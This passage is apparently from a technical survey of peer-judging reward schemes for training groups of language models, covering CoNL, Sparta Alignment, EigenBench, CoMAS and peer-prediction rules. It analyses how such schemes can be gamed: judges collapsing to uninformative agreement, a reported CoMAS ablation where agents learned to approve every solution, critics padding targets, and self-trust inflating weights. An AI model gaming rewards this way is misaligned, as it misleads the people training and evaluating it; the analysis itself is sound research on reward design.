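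The equivalent for ballots is to divide the number of a judge's votes that match the majority by the number of pairs the program assigned to that judge. Leaving out a pair then lowers the judge's score as much as disagreeing with the majority does. The program could still give partial credit for a readable tie, so that judges aren't pushed to guess.

### Opposite verdicts in the two orders

A judge that sees each pair in both orders may pick a different entry each time. In *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale*, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) use Claude Opus 4.5 as an outside judge to compare how well different agent systems complete 30 tasks, such as making slides or web pages. If the verdicts for the two orders agree, the program records that verdict. If they conflict, it records a tie. If one order produces an error, it uses the verdict from the other.

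Li and colleagues' results add up to 178 ties in 900 comparisons, or about 20%. The share was 27% for documents and 25% for visual design, but about 16% for data analysis, videos and web pages. Conflicting verdicts are the only source of ties they describe, so the judge apparently gave conflicting verdicts on about one pair in five.

Qian and colleagues measured how often seven judges still picked the same entry after the two entries swapped places. The judges failed to do so on 16% to 31% of pairs in JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, but on only 5% to 11% of pairs in RewardBench. Contradictions are therefore likely to be common when peers compare entries of similar quality.

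Counting conflicts as ties usually makes more sense than dropping them. Suppose ten judges compare X with Y in both orders. Eight contradict themselves, and the other two prefer X both times. If the eight conflicts count as ties, X's win rate is 0.6, which reflects a slight preference. Dropping them raises it to 1, the same as if all ten judges had preferred X.

Using one verdict when the other order fails is more questionable, because nothing cancels the judge's position bias on that pair. This does little harm if failures are rare and equally likely in both orders. But if replies fail more often when the longer entry comes second, the single verdicts mostly come from comparisons where it came first, so position bias favours or penalizes long entries. The program can retry the failed order before using a single verdict.

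A designer might instead train judges to be consistent. Qian and colleagues mention J1, a method that includes a reward for consistency across the two orders. Such a reward discourages position bias but doesn't by itself make verdicts accurate, since a judge that always prefers the longer entry or calls every pair a tie is also perfectly consistent.

### Released code and failure rates

The CoNL paper doesn't link to training code, so its prompts and formulas are the only guide to how the program reads ballots. Sui and Hooi trained the models with Tinker, for which Thinking Machines publishes example programs. The company's *Tinker Cookbook* describes its multi-agent example as self-play and cross-play. The examples in *Multiturn Training*, also from the company, are guessing a number, Twenty Questions and tic-tac-toe. Agents don't compare one another's answers in any of these games, so the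 examples don't provide a ready-made ballot parser.

This makes CoNL hard to reproduce exactly, because two programs could both follow the paper and still treat ties, repeated votes and incomplete ballots differently. As the example with C's ballot showed, such choices can halve an agent's disadvantage or increase it by more than half.

Sui and Hooi also don't report how many ballots were unreadable during training. The closest evidence comes from Qian and colleagues, who reward their judge for using the required sections and fields. This reward stopped improving after about 50 training steps, while the rewards for correct verdicts and useful discussion were still improving. This suggests that a model learns a format fairly quickly when rewarded for it. Without the format reward, the judge's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 89.0% on RewardBench and from 87.5% to 85.6% on RM-Bench, another test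 for judges. Neither result gives a failure rate for peer voting, where the judges may be smaller and the ballots may earn no reward for their format.

Even a low failure rate would affect many tasks. If each ballot independently has a 5% chance of being unreadable, at least one fails on 19% of tasks with four agents and on 34% with eight. Asking about each pair separately limits the loss to one vote per failed reply. Recording failures by agent and by type during training also helps to show whether one agent's ballots start to fail more often than the others'. If they do, the cause may be a harmless formatting habit, or the agent may be learning that failed ballots increase its reward.

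## Giving some judges more weight than others

All the scoring rules so far count each judge's vote equally. Some methods instead give more weight to judges whose own answers have done well, on the theory that these agents also judge better.

### Equal weights in a panel of three

Hernandez and colleagues gave each judge equal weight in their method, Panel of Peers. Three vision-language models each answered a question about an image 15 times. All three then marked each of the 45 answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, correctness, verbosity, coherence and complexity. The team divided the sum of each judge's five marks by 25 and averaged the results over the judges. If the best answer averaged at least 0.85, they paired it as a good example with the worst answer as a bad one. They fine-tuned all three models on these pairs, then repeated the process twice.

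The panel's score rose from 48% to 57%, and all three models improved by almost the same amount. Fine-tuning one of them on the data set's own answers, instead of answers the panel had chosen, produced only 54%. The gains varied widely between benchmarks. Scores on ScienceQA rose by 17 to 29 points, but the models' training data included that benchmark's training set. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image, no model gained much more than two points.

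Hernandez and colleagues also tried using the lowest of the three marks, which lets the harshest judge decide, and it did slightly worse than the plain average. An average that accounts for how much the judges disagree about an answer did slightly better, but they kept the plain average because it was simpler. Letting models mark their own answers also made little difference.

None of these variants gives more weight to a judge with a better record, and this study would have been a poor test of that idea. The three models started within one point of each other on average, so weights based on overall ability would have been almost equal. Under the filtering as described, weights also could not have reversed the verdict on any pair that passed. A good and a bad example had to differ by 0.75, and the lowest possible average is 0.2, so a pair could pass only if all three judges preferred the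 same answer.

### The case for unequal weights

Suppose one judge picks the better entry 90% of the time, two others each do so 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. With equal weights, the majority is right 79% of the time, whereas following the best judge alone gives 90%. In general, the most accurate rule weights an independent judge with accuracy p by log(p / (1 − p)). Here the best judge gets a weight of 2.20 and the others get 0.41 each, so the two weaker judges together can't outvote the best one.

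The risk is that the program mistakenly gives the decisive weight to one of the weaker judges. In the same example, this lowers accuracy to 60%, well below the result with equal weights.

Votes can be weighted as easily as marks. In the example with A, B, C and D, doubling the weight of A's votes raises B's win rate from 0.67 to 0.75 and C's from 0.33 to 0.375, and lowers D's from 0.17 to 0.125. A's win rate stays at 0.83 because A doesn't judge its own entry.

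The program has no direct measure of each judge's accuracy, so it usually weights judges by reputation instead, a running score of how each agent's own entries have fared. This requires agents that last from one task to the next. Copies of a shared policy that differ only in random sampling have no separate records, although fixed personas could have them.

Weighting judges by reputation assumes that agents who answer well also judge well. Chang and colleagues explicitly assume this in EigenBench, their ranking of models by values, but they doubt that it always holds. They suggest that kind models are probably better judges of kindness, but that plainspoken models may be no better than others at judging plainspokenness.

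Their best evidence comes from GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. Fifteen models judged one another's multiple-choice answers without seeing the correct ones. The resulting ranking agreed with the models' true ranking on 93 of the 105 pairs. But multiple-choice questions are an especially favourable case, because a judge that knows the right option can vote for it, which makes answering and judging nearly the same skill. The result also doesn't show that the weights helped, since a plain average of the same votes might have done as well.

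Other evidence is mixed. Hernandez and colleagues got better results when two much larger models marked the panel's answers, which suggests that more able models are better judges when the difference in size is large. But in Yu's spacecraft test, the stronger Gemini model was hardly better than the weaker one at direct comparison. Peers usually differ less than a 7-billion-parameter model does from a 40-billion-parameter one, so Yu's result may be more relevant to them.

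### How Sparta Alignment uses reputation

In Sparta Alignment, Jiang and colleagues use reputation to choose opponents as well as to weight judges. All ten models start with the same reputation. For each prompt, the program goes through these steps:

1. It picks one model at random. With probability 0.6, it also picks the opponent at random. Otherwise, it chooses among the five models with the closest reputations.
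2. Both models answer, and each of the other eight marks each answer on a ten-point scale.
3. The program averages the marks for each answer, weighting each judge by its reputation.
4. The answer with the higher average becomes the preferred one in a training pair. As written, the algorithm gives an exact tie to the opponent.
5. The winner's reputation rises and the loser's falls.

After 1,000 prompts, all ten models train on the collected pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one without a separate reward model. The whole process runs for eight iterations.

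Weighting the average by reputation can change which answer wins. Suppose three judges give answer X marks of 8, 6 and 5 and answer Y marks of 6, 7 and 7. With equal weights, Y wins by 6.67 to 6.33. If the first judge has three times the reputation of each of the others, X wins by 7.0 to 6.4. Part of this judge's influence comes from its wide spread of marks. A judge that gives almost every answer a 7 has little effect, however high its reputation. This wouldn't happen with pairwise votes.

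Another rule reduces the weight of low-ranked judges. In the second iteration, it gives the judge with the lowest reputation a weight of zero. In the third, it multiplies the second-lowest judge's reputation by 0.1, in the fourth it multiplies the third-lowest judge's by 0.2, and so on. These reductions are permanent, even if the model later improves. By the eighth iteration, they can affect seven of the ten judges.

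### Results from ten models

Jiang and colleagues compared Sparta with Self-Rewarding, Meta-Rewarding, SPIN and SPPO. SPIN had access to the correct answers in the training data, and SPPO used an outside reward model. The middle column of figures below shows the best result from any of these four methods.

| Test | Best starting model | Best other method | Sparta |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.599 | 0.623 | 0.662 |
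| Normad-Country (cultural norms) | 0.688 | 0.699 | 0.688 |
| Normad-Value | 0.681 | 0.696 | 0.715 |
| Normad-Rule of Thumb | 0.700 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Knowledge Crosswords | 0.550 | 0.580 | 0.560 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.778 | 0.785 | 0.813 |
| MATH, easy | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.530 |
| MATH, medium | 0.389 | 0.385 | 0.396 |
| MATH, hard | 0.199 | 0.210 | 0.212 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.410 | 0.421 | 0.424 |
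| COM² (common sense, out of 10) | 5.27 | 5.74 | 6.35 |
| Alpaca (following instructions, out of 10) | 5.36 | 5.56 | 7.12 |

Sparta did not improve on the best starting model on Normad-Country, and SPIN beat it on Knowledge Crosswords. The claim that Sparta came first on ten of the twelve tests counts a tie with Self-Rewarding as a first place. Many of its other leads are small.

The two largest relative gains over the other methods, 28% on Alpaca and 11% on COM², came on open-ended tasks scored by Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model that may share some of the peer judges' preferences. The improvement on GSM8K is smaller but more convincing, because its answers are either right or wrong.

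Jiang and colleagues trained ten models for eight iterations, which produced 80 saved versions. For each test, they chose the version that did best on a separate set of validation questions and reported its score on the test questions. This is a fair estimate of how good the chosen version is, but a method that trains one model for eight iterations has only eight versions to choose from. The final choice also relied on labelled questions rather than reputation.

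Reputation would have been an unreliable guide to the models' actual performance, since the correlation between the two averaged only 0.21 across the twelve tests. Even the highest correlation, 0.52 on Knowledge Crosswords, could easily be due to chance, because with ten models a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. These figures compare reputation with answering ability, so they don't directly measure how well the high-reputation models judged.

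Removing parts of the method gives some indirect evidence about that.

| Version | Alpaca | COM² | MedQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 7.12 | 6.35 | 0.662 | 0.813 |
| No preference for opponents of similar reputation | 6.74 | 5.96 | 0.659 | 0.804 |
| No permanent reductions in weight | 6.63 | 6.10 | 0.651 | 0.781 |
| No reputation updates | 6.17 | 5.49 | 0.647 | 0.765 |

Without updates, all reputations stay equal, so the method loses both the weighting and the matching of similar opponents. The version in the second row loses only the matching. The further drop from the second row to the last therefore roughly shows what weighting adds, and it is sizeable on three of the four tests. On GSM8K, the version without updates finished below the best starting model. However, if the permanent reductions still apply when all reputations are equal, the program has to silence judges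 arbitrarily, which could make equal weighting look worse than it is.

### The reputation update compared with Elo

Jiang and colleagues describe their update as an adaptation of Elo and say that it gives larger gains for beating stronger opponents. In standard Elo, a player's rating changes by

K × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, K sets the size of the steps, and the expected result depends on the difference in rating. A player who leads by 200 points has an expected result of 0.76. With K = 32, this player gains only 7.7 points for a win, while the weaker player would gain 24.3.

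In Sparta, the change in model i's reputation after a contest with model j is

κ × (sᵢ − sⱼ) × tanh(σᵢ) × max(|Φ(z) − Φ(−z)|, ε)

with z = (Rᵢ − Rⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²)

Here κ is a constant, which the team set to 1, and s is an answer's weighted average mark. R is a model's reputation, and σ measures how much that reputation has fluctuated recently. Tanh turns σ into a number between 0 and 1, so stable reputations change more slowly. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ(z) is i's estimated chance of winning and Φ(−z) is j's. The small constant ε keeps the last factor above zero.

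The absolute value in that last factor removes the information about which model was the favourite. If i has a 92% chance and j an 8% chance, the difference is 0.84 whichever of them wins. Suppose that one model's reputation is 2 points higher than the other's, both have σ = 1, and the winner's average mark is 2 points higher. The winner then gains

1 × 2 × 0.76 × 0.84 ≈ 1.28

The formula also gives evenly matched models almost nothing, because their chances of winning are equal and only ε remains. The table uses ε = 0.01 from a later method with the same kind of update, introduced in *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

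| Who wins | Winner's gain in the example for Sparta | Winner's gain under Elo, with a 200-point gap between unequal players |
|---|---|---|
| The favourite | 1.28 | 7.7 |
| One of two equals | 0.015 | 16 |
| The underdog | 1.28 | 24.3 |

Under the printed formula, for the same margin and σ, a favourite gains as much from winning as an underdog does, and a model gains about 84 times as much from beating a much weaker model as from beating an equal. This contradicts the paper's description. The code could differ from the formula, but Hahn and colleagues print the same absolute value.

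Elo ratings settle because a favourite gains less from each win as its lead grows. Once the rating gap reflects how often each player wins, the expected change is zero. In Sparta's formula, the last factor grows with the lead, up to a maximum of 1, so there is no level at which the reputation of a model that keeps winning by the same margin should stop rising. The stability term and matches against close rivals can slow the rise, but neither corrects a reputation that is already too high.

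The formula also puts no lower limit on a judge's reputation. If a reputation became negative, the weighted average would count that judge's marks in reverse, so Hahn and colleagues set a minimum.

### The Stackelberg-game method

Hahn and colleagues keep Sparta's weighted judging but change which prompts the models compete on. They use a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and followers respond. The leader is a bandit algorithm, and the followers are the models. The algorithm chooses among 64 instructions, learning by trial which ones give the highest rewards while still occasionally trying the others.

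An instruction receives a high reward when it is hard but manageable and the two answers differ in quality by about a target amount. This target starts at 60% of the marking scale and falls to 15%, so the models learn from clear contrasts first and subtler ones later. Similarly, the program is designed to pair models with very different reputations early in training and models with similar reputations towards the end.

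One version trains on preference pairs with DPO, as Sparta does. In the other, each model writes four answers to a prompt, and GRPO uses the weighted average of the judges' scores as the reward for each answer. Hahn and colleagues tested both versions on twelve benchmarks with three pools of models, and ran Sparta with the same matching schedule and reputation system.

| Pool | Sparta | New method with DPO | New method with GRPO |
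|---|---|---|---|
| 9 specialized models | 0.524 | 0.548 | 0.563 |
| 8 models from academic research projects | 0.533 | 0.540 | 0.544 |
| 4 general models | 0.579 | 0.576 | 0.609 |

The version with GRPO beat Sparta by 7.4%, 2.1% and 5.2%, but it changes both the choice of instructions and the training algorithm, so the version with DPO is the better test of the leader. The DPO version gained 2.4 points in the first pool and 0.7 in the second, and lost 0.3 in the third.

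None of these comparisons tests the weights, because all three methods use them. According to the paper's abstract, reputation-weighted judging accounts for part of the improvement. But the paper's ablations vary the opponents, the pool size and the type of leader, and none gives the judges equal weights.

The models' reputations in this method started at the same value, spread out, and settled by the fourth or fifth iteration, with different models leading on different tasks. Hahn and colleagues interpret this as the models finding their true competitive order, but the design may explain some of the settling. Later contests pair models with similar reputations, where the update formula produces very small changes, and the program halves the step size as a model's record grows. Reputations would therefore tend to stop moving even if the order were wrong.

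### Deriving trust from the votes

EigenBench does without a separate reputation formula. Chang and colleagues calculate each judge's weight from the votes themselves, in three stages.

First, they fit an extended Bradley–Terry model in which an answer's strength depends on who is judging. Each judge has a list of numbers describing what it looks for, each author has a list describing what its answers offer, and the match between the two lists determines the author's strength in that judge's eyes. The fit also allows ties. Second, for each judge, they estimate the probability that it would pick each author's answer as the best of all. These probabilities make up one row of a "trust matrix" T, and each row adds up to 1. Third, they look for weights t that satisfy

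tⱼ = Σᵢ tᵢ Tᵢⱼ

for every model j. In words, a model's weight is the average trust that the judges place in it, counting each judge by its own weight. The program starts with equal weights, applies the formula and repeats until the weights stop changing. Chang and colleagues explain the result as a rotating office. If each judge appointed as its successor the model it thought had answered best, t would be the share of time that each model spent as judge.

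The rotating office also shows a weakness, since a judge can reappoint itself. Take three models, where C trusts mainly itself:

| | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Judge B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Judge C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| EigenBench weights | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| EigenBench weights without self-trust | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

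A and B both rank C last. With equal weights, C's trust in itself lifts it to second place, and with EigenBench's weights C comes first. If the program removes each model's trust in itself and rescales the rows, C drops back to last. A training method that used EigenBench's weights would therefore have an even greater need to exclude self-comparisons than one that used equal weights.

Giving each judge a single weight also treats every disagreement as a difference in competence. In one of Chang and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 Haiku played twenty historical figures and judged the kindness of their answers. The judges fell on a spectrum from secular figures such as Richard Feynman to religious ones such as Pope Francis, so the weights partly determine whose idea of kindness counts.

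### Winners as judges of later contests

Any scheme that gives more weight as judges to agents whose answers win creates a feedback loop. Suppose that six of ten agents write short answers and prefer them as judges, while the other four write and prefer long ones. Short answers win more often, so the reputations of the first six rise. Once those reputations have doubled, the other four hold 25% of the total weight instead of 40%. Short answers then win more of the close contests, and training on the results pushes all ten agents to write them, whether or not they are better.

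The loop is useful if the early winners are better judges, since it gradually reduces the influence of poor ones. But it can also magnify a shared taste or a few lucky results. Sparta's update formula strengthens the loop by rewarding favourites for expected wins, and because reductions in weight are permanent, an early misjudgement can have a lasting effect.

Jiang and colleagues observed that their ten models separated into tiers, with some staying near the top and others sinking. They acknowledge that if weak models reached the upper tier, their errors could spread through the pool. We can't tell from the tiers alone whether this happened, because real differences in ability would also produce them. Repeating the training with the same models and different random draws would help check this. If different models ended up on top each time, their reputations would mostly reflect luck.

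Weighting judges also connects tasks that would otherwise be separate. If an agent never judges its own entry, its votes cannot affect its reward on the current task. But they change its rivals' reputations, which affects how much those rivals' votes count when they judge the agent's later entries. A rule that is impartial on every task may therefore not be impartial over a whole training run.

One way to avoid the loop is to use ratings only for choosing opponents. Elo-Evolve does this and has an outside judge decide the contests. A high rating changes which opponents a model meets but gives it no influence over the verdicts. The drawback is that no peer corrects the judge's biases.

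If peers do the judging, the program can keep separate records of how well each agent answers and how well it judges, and base the weights on the judging record. Jiang and colleagues already used labelled validation questions to choose their final model. On the tests with checkable answers, they could have used the same questions to measure how often each judge rated a right answer above a wrong one.

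## Rewarding agents for how well they judge

How well an agent judges could be measured directly with labelled questions, but most tasks that suit peer judging have no labels. An agent's own reward can't train it to judge, because under an impartial rule that reward doesn't depend on how the agent votes.

The simplest option is to leave ballots out of the update and hope that judging improves along with writing, but then nothing prevents judging from getting worse.

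The alternatives reward judges without needing ground truth. The program can reward a judge for voting with the majority or for being consistent. SERL rewards consistency by checking each of a model's votes against the ranking that all its votes produce. The program can also reward criticism that helps an author improve its entry. Or it can use peer prediction, which rewards judges only for agreement beyond what they would reach without reading the entries. CoNL combines the reward for voting with the majority and the reward for criticism.

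### CoNL's four rounds and three rewards

In CoNL, Sui and Hooi run four agents on a shared policy. The agents' personas are a formalist, a pattern-finder, a sceptic and a synthesizer. Each task has four rounds:

1. Each agent writes a solution.
2. Each agent reads all the solutions, ranks them through pairwise comparisons, and criticises whichever agents it chooses. No agent sees another's ranking.
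3. Each agent reads the criticism of its own solution, along with everyone's original solutions, and then revises or defends its work.
4. Each agent ranks the revised solutions.

These conversations can exceed the 32,000 tokens the training service allows, so the program can compress solutions and criticism into summaries. Judges may then vote on a summary that omits the author's mistake.

The program fits Bradley–Terry scores to the rankings from round 2 and again to those from round 4. Writing V for an agent's initial score and V′ for its final score, the rewards for agent i are

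answer reward = V′ᵢ

criticism reward = Σₖ max(0, V′ₖ − Vₖ), summed over the agents k that i criticised

judging reward = votes on i's final ballot that match the majority / all votes on i's final ballot

The combined reward adds these with weights of 1, 2 and 1. But each passage that an agent writes is trained only on its own part of the total:

| Passage | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Initial solution | Answer reward | 1 |
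| Initial ranking | None | – |
| Criticism | Criticism reward | 2 |
| Revised solution | Answer reward | 1 |
| Final ranking | Judging reward | 1 |

Agents get no reward for their initial ranking, because they could otherwise learn to rank their targets low at first and collect a larger reward when the targets' scores recovered. The program calculates advantages by subtracting a learned baseline, as PPO does, instead of the group's average.

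### How well CoNL worked

Sui and Hooi trained four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy for one of them, Qwen3-8B. The self-rewarding method uses the same four-round conversation but rewards only the revised answer, which scores 1 if it matches the group's most common answer and 0 otherwise.

| Benchmark | Untrained, one answer | Self-rewarding | CoNL |
|---|---|---|---|
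| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 60.0% | 69.8% | 76.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 60.0% | 70.2% | 73.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 67.0% | 74.8% | 79.2% |
| DeepMath | 70.5% | 78.8% | 87.1% |
| FrontierScience | 43.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| USACO (competitive programming) | 10.2% | 16.8% | 19.5% |

Across all four models and six benchmarks, CoNL beat the self-rewarding method in 22 of 24 comparisons. Some of the leads are small in absolute terms. For example, the 6.7-point lead on AIME 2024 amounts to two of its 30 problems.

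The gain over the untrained model is harder to interpret because it combines the effect of training with the effect of the conversation. CoNL's accuracy is that of the answer with the highest final score after four agents have criticised and revised one another's work, whereas the untrained model wrote one answer alone. Sui and Hooi don't report how the untrained model does in the full CoNL conversation, so we can't tell how much of the 16.5-point gain on AIME 2024 comes from training.

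The models also trained on problems from the benchmarks used to test them, although without the answers. The self-rewarding method trained on the same problems, so the comparison between the two is fair, but we can't tell from the results how well CoNL would do on new problems. Sui and Hooi designed CoNL for tasks such as creative writing and ethical reasoning, but they tested it only on problems with checkable answers.

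Removing parts of the method gives some idea of what each contributes. The rank correlation below measures how well the agents' final scores match the correctness of their answers.

| Version | DeepMath accuracy | DeepMath rank correlation | AIME 2025 accuracy | AIME 2025 rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.1% | 0.78 | 73.5% | 0.65 |
| No criticism reward | 83.5% | 0.55 | 68.2% | 0.44 |
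| No judging reward | 85.2% | 0.68 | 70.5% | 0.56 |
| No answer reward | 84.8% | 0.70 | 69.8% | 0.58 |
| No blind ranking | 82.5% | 0.45 | 67.5% | 0.39 |

A correlation of 0.78 is better than it looks, because correctness has only two values, which limits the correlation. Even a perfect ranking of four answers, with no tied scores, would give a correlation of only 0.77 when one or three are right and 0.89 when two are. If Sui and Hooi calculated the correlation in the standard way, CoNL's judges were close to perfect on DeepMath.

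The largest drop in the table, from 0.78 to 0.45, is for the version without blind ranking, but it isn't clear what that version changed. Blind ranking means that agents can't see one another's initial rankings, so the drop could come from judges copying or reacting to other votes. But an appendix cites the same drop as evidence for a different safeguard, giving the initial ranking no reward. The result supports protecting the initial ranking in some way, but it doesn't establish which safeguard matters.

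Removing the judging reward lowers accuracy on DeepMath by 1.9 points, while removing the criticism reward lowers it by 3.6 points. Accuracy stays at 84.8% when solutions earn no reward. Much of CoNL's advantage must therefore come from something other than training the solutions directly, such as the conversation, better criticism or a better choice of final answer.

Sui and Hooi also measured how often revision corrected a wrong solution or spoiled a right one. On DeepMath, agents corrected 82.4% of their wrong solutions and spoiled 3.1% of their right ones. On AIME 2025, the figures were 41.2% and 9.4%. Sui and Hooi attribute the corrections to criticism, but agents also see their rivals' solutions before revising, so they may have adopted a better answer instead.

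### Two wrong answers that the judges endorsed

The paper prints three conversations as examples, and two of them treat a wrong answer as correct.

The first problem asks for the largest value of x² + y² if

log₂(2x + y) = log₄(4xy)

A logarithm to base 4 is half the logarithm to base 2, so this requires (2x + y)² = 4xy, which simplifies to 4x² + y² = 0. For real numbers, this holds only when x = y = 0, where neither logarithm exists. The problem as printed has no solution, yet Sui and Hooi give 5 as the correct answer.

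The critic in this conversation derived 4x² + y² = 0, dismissed it as a slip and arrived at 5/16 instead. The author then changed its answer from "unbounded" to 5, which didn't follow from the criticism. Its score rose from 0.43 to 0.71, and the critic received a reward for the improvement.

In the second problem, a bug starts at one corner of a cube and moves along a random edge at each step. The task is to find the probability that it is back at the start after seven moves. Each move changes the bug's distance from the start by one edge, so after seven moves the distance must be odd and the probability is zero. The judges nevertheless gave a score of 0.82 to the answer 91/729, which the paper also presents as correct.

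A critic correctly suspected an error in the author's probabilities for moving from a corner two steps from the start. Two of that corner's three edges lead closer to the start, but the author calculated as if two led further away. The author defended the calculation, its score barely changed, and the critic earned nothing. Sui and Hooi describe this criticism as a false alarm.

The third conversation reaches the right answer, 496, but all four agents' scores rise, taking the average from 0.53 to 0.71. This is puzzling because Bradley–Terry scores are relative, so they can't show that everyone has improved. The examples also multiply the criticism reward by 5 instead of the stated weight of 2. These errors don't affect the accuracy figures, which come from answer keys. The examples still illustrate how a group can agree on a wrong answer and reward the critic that leads an author to it, while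 giving nothing to a critic with a valid doubt.

### What majority agreement rewards

If every judge always votes for the agent with the lower number, all the ballots match and every judge earns the full reward of 1 without reading anything. A judge that starts voting honestly will sometimes disagree with the rest and earn less. Game theorists call this an equilibrium because no judge gains by changing its behaviour alone. The equilibrium is uninformative because the votes don't depend on what the entries contain.

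Honest voting earns less reward than voting by number, which matches the majority 100% of the time. Suppose a group has five agents, each pair of entries has three judges, and each judge independently picks the better entry 65% of the time. An honest judge's vote then matches the majority of the three votes, including its own, 77% of the time. Honest voting is also an equilibrium in this case, since a single judge that reversed its votes would match the majority only 68% of the time.

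The incentive to follow a shared bias is strongest when two entries are hard to tell apart. Honest votes are then close to coin tosses and match the majority 75% of the time. If the judges share even a slight preference for longer entries, following it makes them agree more often, so training strengthens the preference. The reward also discourages unusual insight, because if only one of the three judges notices a serious error, it gets no reward for voting against the flawed entry.

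Giving each judge its own shuffled labels prevents judges from agreeing based on agent number, but they can still agree based on something they all see, such as length or confident wording. Group size also matters. With four agents, if agents don't judge pairs that include themselves, each pair has only two judges, so a judge can match a majority only if the other agrees.

CoNL's other rewards may keep its judges from settling on an uninformative rule, such as ranking agents by number. If judges followed that rule in both rounds, no agent's score would change, so all criticism would earn zero. But final rankings are trained only on the judging reward, so the missing criticism reward wouldn't directly lead judges back to honest voting.

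### What the criticism reward measures

Because CoNL's scores are relative, every critic earns zero if all four agents fix a serious error and improve equally.

Critics can, however, earn a reward from random changes in score. Suppose the four entries are equally good in both rounds and the judges pick winners by chance. If the scores are win rates over six comparisons and any fall counts as zero, each agent's score rises by 0.11 on average. A critic that targets all three rivals would then earn about 0.34 for criticism that had no effect. That is more than the 0.28 rise in the logarithm example, where the author did change its answer.

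The learned baseline can remove a constant bonus of this kind, but not the advantage of naming more targets. The reward is a sum that leaves out negative changes, so adding a target can never lower it. Agents may criticise as many others as they like, and the formula doesn't stop them from naming themselves.

Critics of the same agent also receive the same reward for its improvement. Suppose B finds the error in A's solution, C complains about a correct step, and D offers a vague remark. If A uses B's advice and its score rises by 0.2, all three critics earn 0.2. Over many tasks, good critics should still earn more on average, because the agents they criticize improve more often. But the signal is weak, and it weakens further as more critics comment on each solution.

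A more direct measure would have judges compare each author's revised solution with the original, without knowing which is which. Improvement would then count even if every author improved. To tell how much each critic helped, the program could also generate a separate revision for each piece of criticism, which would require up to 12 revisions for four agents and up to 56 for eight.

### Solver, critic and scorer in CoMAS

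CoMAS, a method by Xue and colleagues, rewards each piece of criticism separately. One agent solves a problem, another critiques the solution, and a third reads both and assigns a score from 1 to 3. The score determines how a reward of 1 is split between the solver and the critic.

| Score | Meaning | Solver's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The solution is right and the criticism fails | 1 | 0 |
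| 2 | The criticism finds only minor flaws | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | The criticism finds a fatal error | 0 | 1 |

CoMAS rewards critics for finding faults but trains the final judgement only for format. The scorer earns 0 for a readable score and −1 for an unreadable one, so it has no incentive to favour either side, but also no direct incentive to be accurate.

The split gives critics a reason to look for errors instead of offering praise. But a critic facing a perfect solution earns nothing unless it misleads the scorer, and the solver can't reply before the score. The program also draws an agent at random for each role, so with four agents, the scorer is also the solver or the critic about 44% of the time.

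One of the paper's examples shows how loosely the reward can match the quality of criticism. The solver was calculating the length of a copper wire and used a radius ten times too large, which gave 49 cm instead of about 5,000 cm. The critic noticed the error, but it also objected to a correct volume, misread a formula and repeated the wrong length as the right one. The scorer correctly gave the lowest score but blamed an incorrect value of π. The critic received the full reward for its whole evaluation, including the false objections.

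The table shows accuracy averaged over seven benchmarks in the main experiment with four agents, calculated from the published results. MAPoRL is a comparison method whose rewards come from checking answers.

| How the agents answer the test questions | Untrained | MAPoRL | CoMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one answer | 54.2% | 55.2% | 55.7% |
| One agent, most common of several answers | 56.9% | 58.2% | 58.9% |
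| Several agents in a debate | 56.5% | 57.9% | 58.3% |
| Several agents conversing through AutoGen | 33.5% | 34.9% | 43.3% |

CoMAS slightly outperformed a method that had access to correct answers, which is encouraging. Its largest gain came with AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, which had lowered the untrained model's accuracy by 21 points. CoMAS recovered about half of that loss. A version that trained a single agent to play all three roles reached 41.4% in the same test, so most of the gain didn't depend on having peers.

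Xue and colleagues also tested a version without a scorer, in which evaluators voted on whether a solution was right. Solvers earned the share of votes in their favour, and evaluators earned a reward for agreeing with one another. The average reward started at about 0.8 and climbed towards 1, because agents learned to approve every solution. Training therefore produced an uninformative equilibrium of the kind described above. The solver's reward probably contributed, since unanimous approval rewarded solvers as well as evaluators.

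The reward rose, but average accuracy with one answer was 54.1%, almost exactly where it had started. Comparing this with the full method's 55.7% may be unfair, because that figure comes from four agents and the stated settings give ablations two. With two agents, the full method reached 54.5%.

### Peer prediction with three votes

Peer prediction is a family of rules for rewarding reports that nobody can check. The name comes from a 2005 paper by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser. The rules compare one participant's report with others', as majority agreement does, but they are designed so that participants get no reward for agreeing on uninformative reports.

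Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, developed a rule for pairwise comparisons. Suppose one judge compares A with B. The program brings in a third entry, C, and looks at a second judge's vote on C and B and a third judge's vote on C and A. The first judge's payment is:

| The other two votes | Payment for voting A over B | Payment for voting B over A |
|---|---|---|
| A beats C, and C beats B | +2 | −2 |
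| C beats both, or loses to both | 0 | 0 |
| B beats C, and C beats A | −2 | +2 |

If A is better than B, C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. A judge that prefers A should therefore expect the outcome in the first row to occur more often than the one in the last.

For example, suppose all six orders of A, B and C are equally likely beforehand. Judges pick the better entry 70% of the time if the two are next to each other in the order, and 90% of the time if they are first and last. When the other judges are honest, on average an honest vote earns 0.32, a reversed vote loses 0.32, and a vote decided by coin toss earns 0.

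Judges also gain nothing by always picking the first entry in the prompt. If the program shows the three pairs as A–B, C–B and C–A and every judge picks the first entry in each, C beats both others and the reward is 0. If the reward were for agreeing with the majority, these judges would receive it in full as long as they all saw the pairs in the same order.

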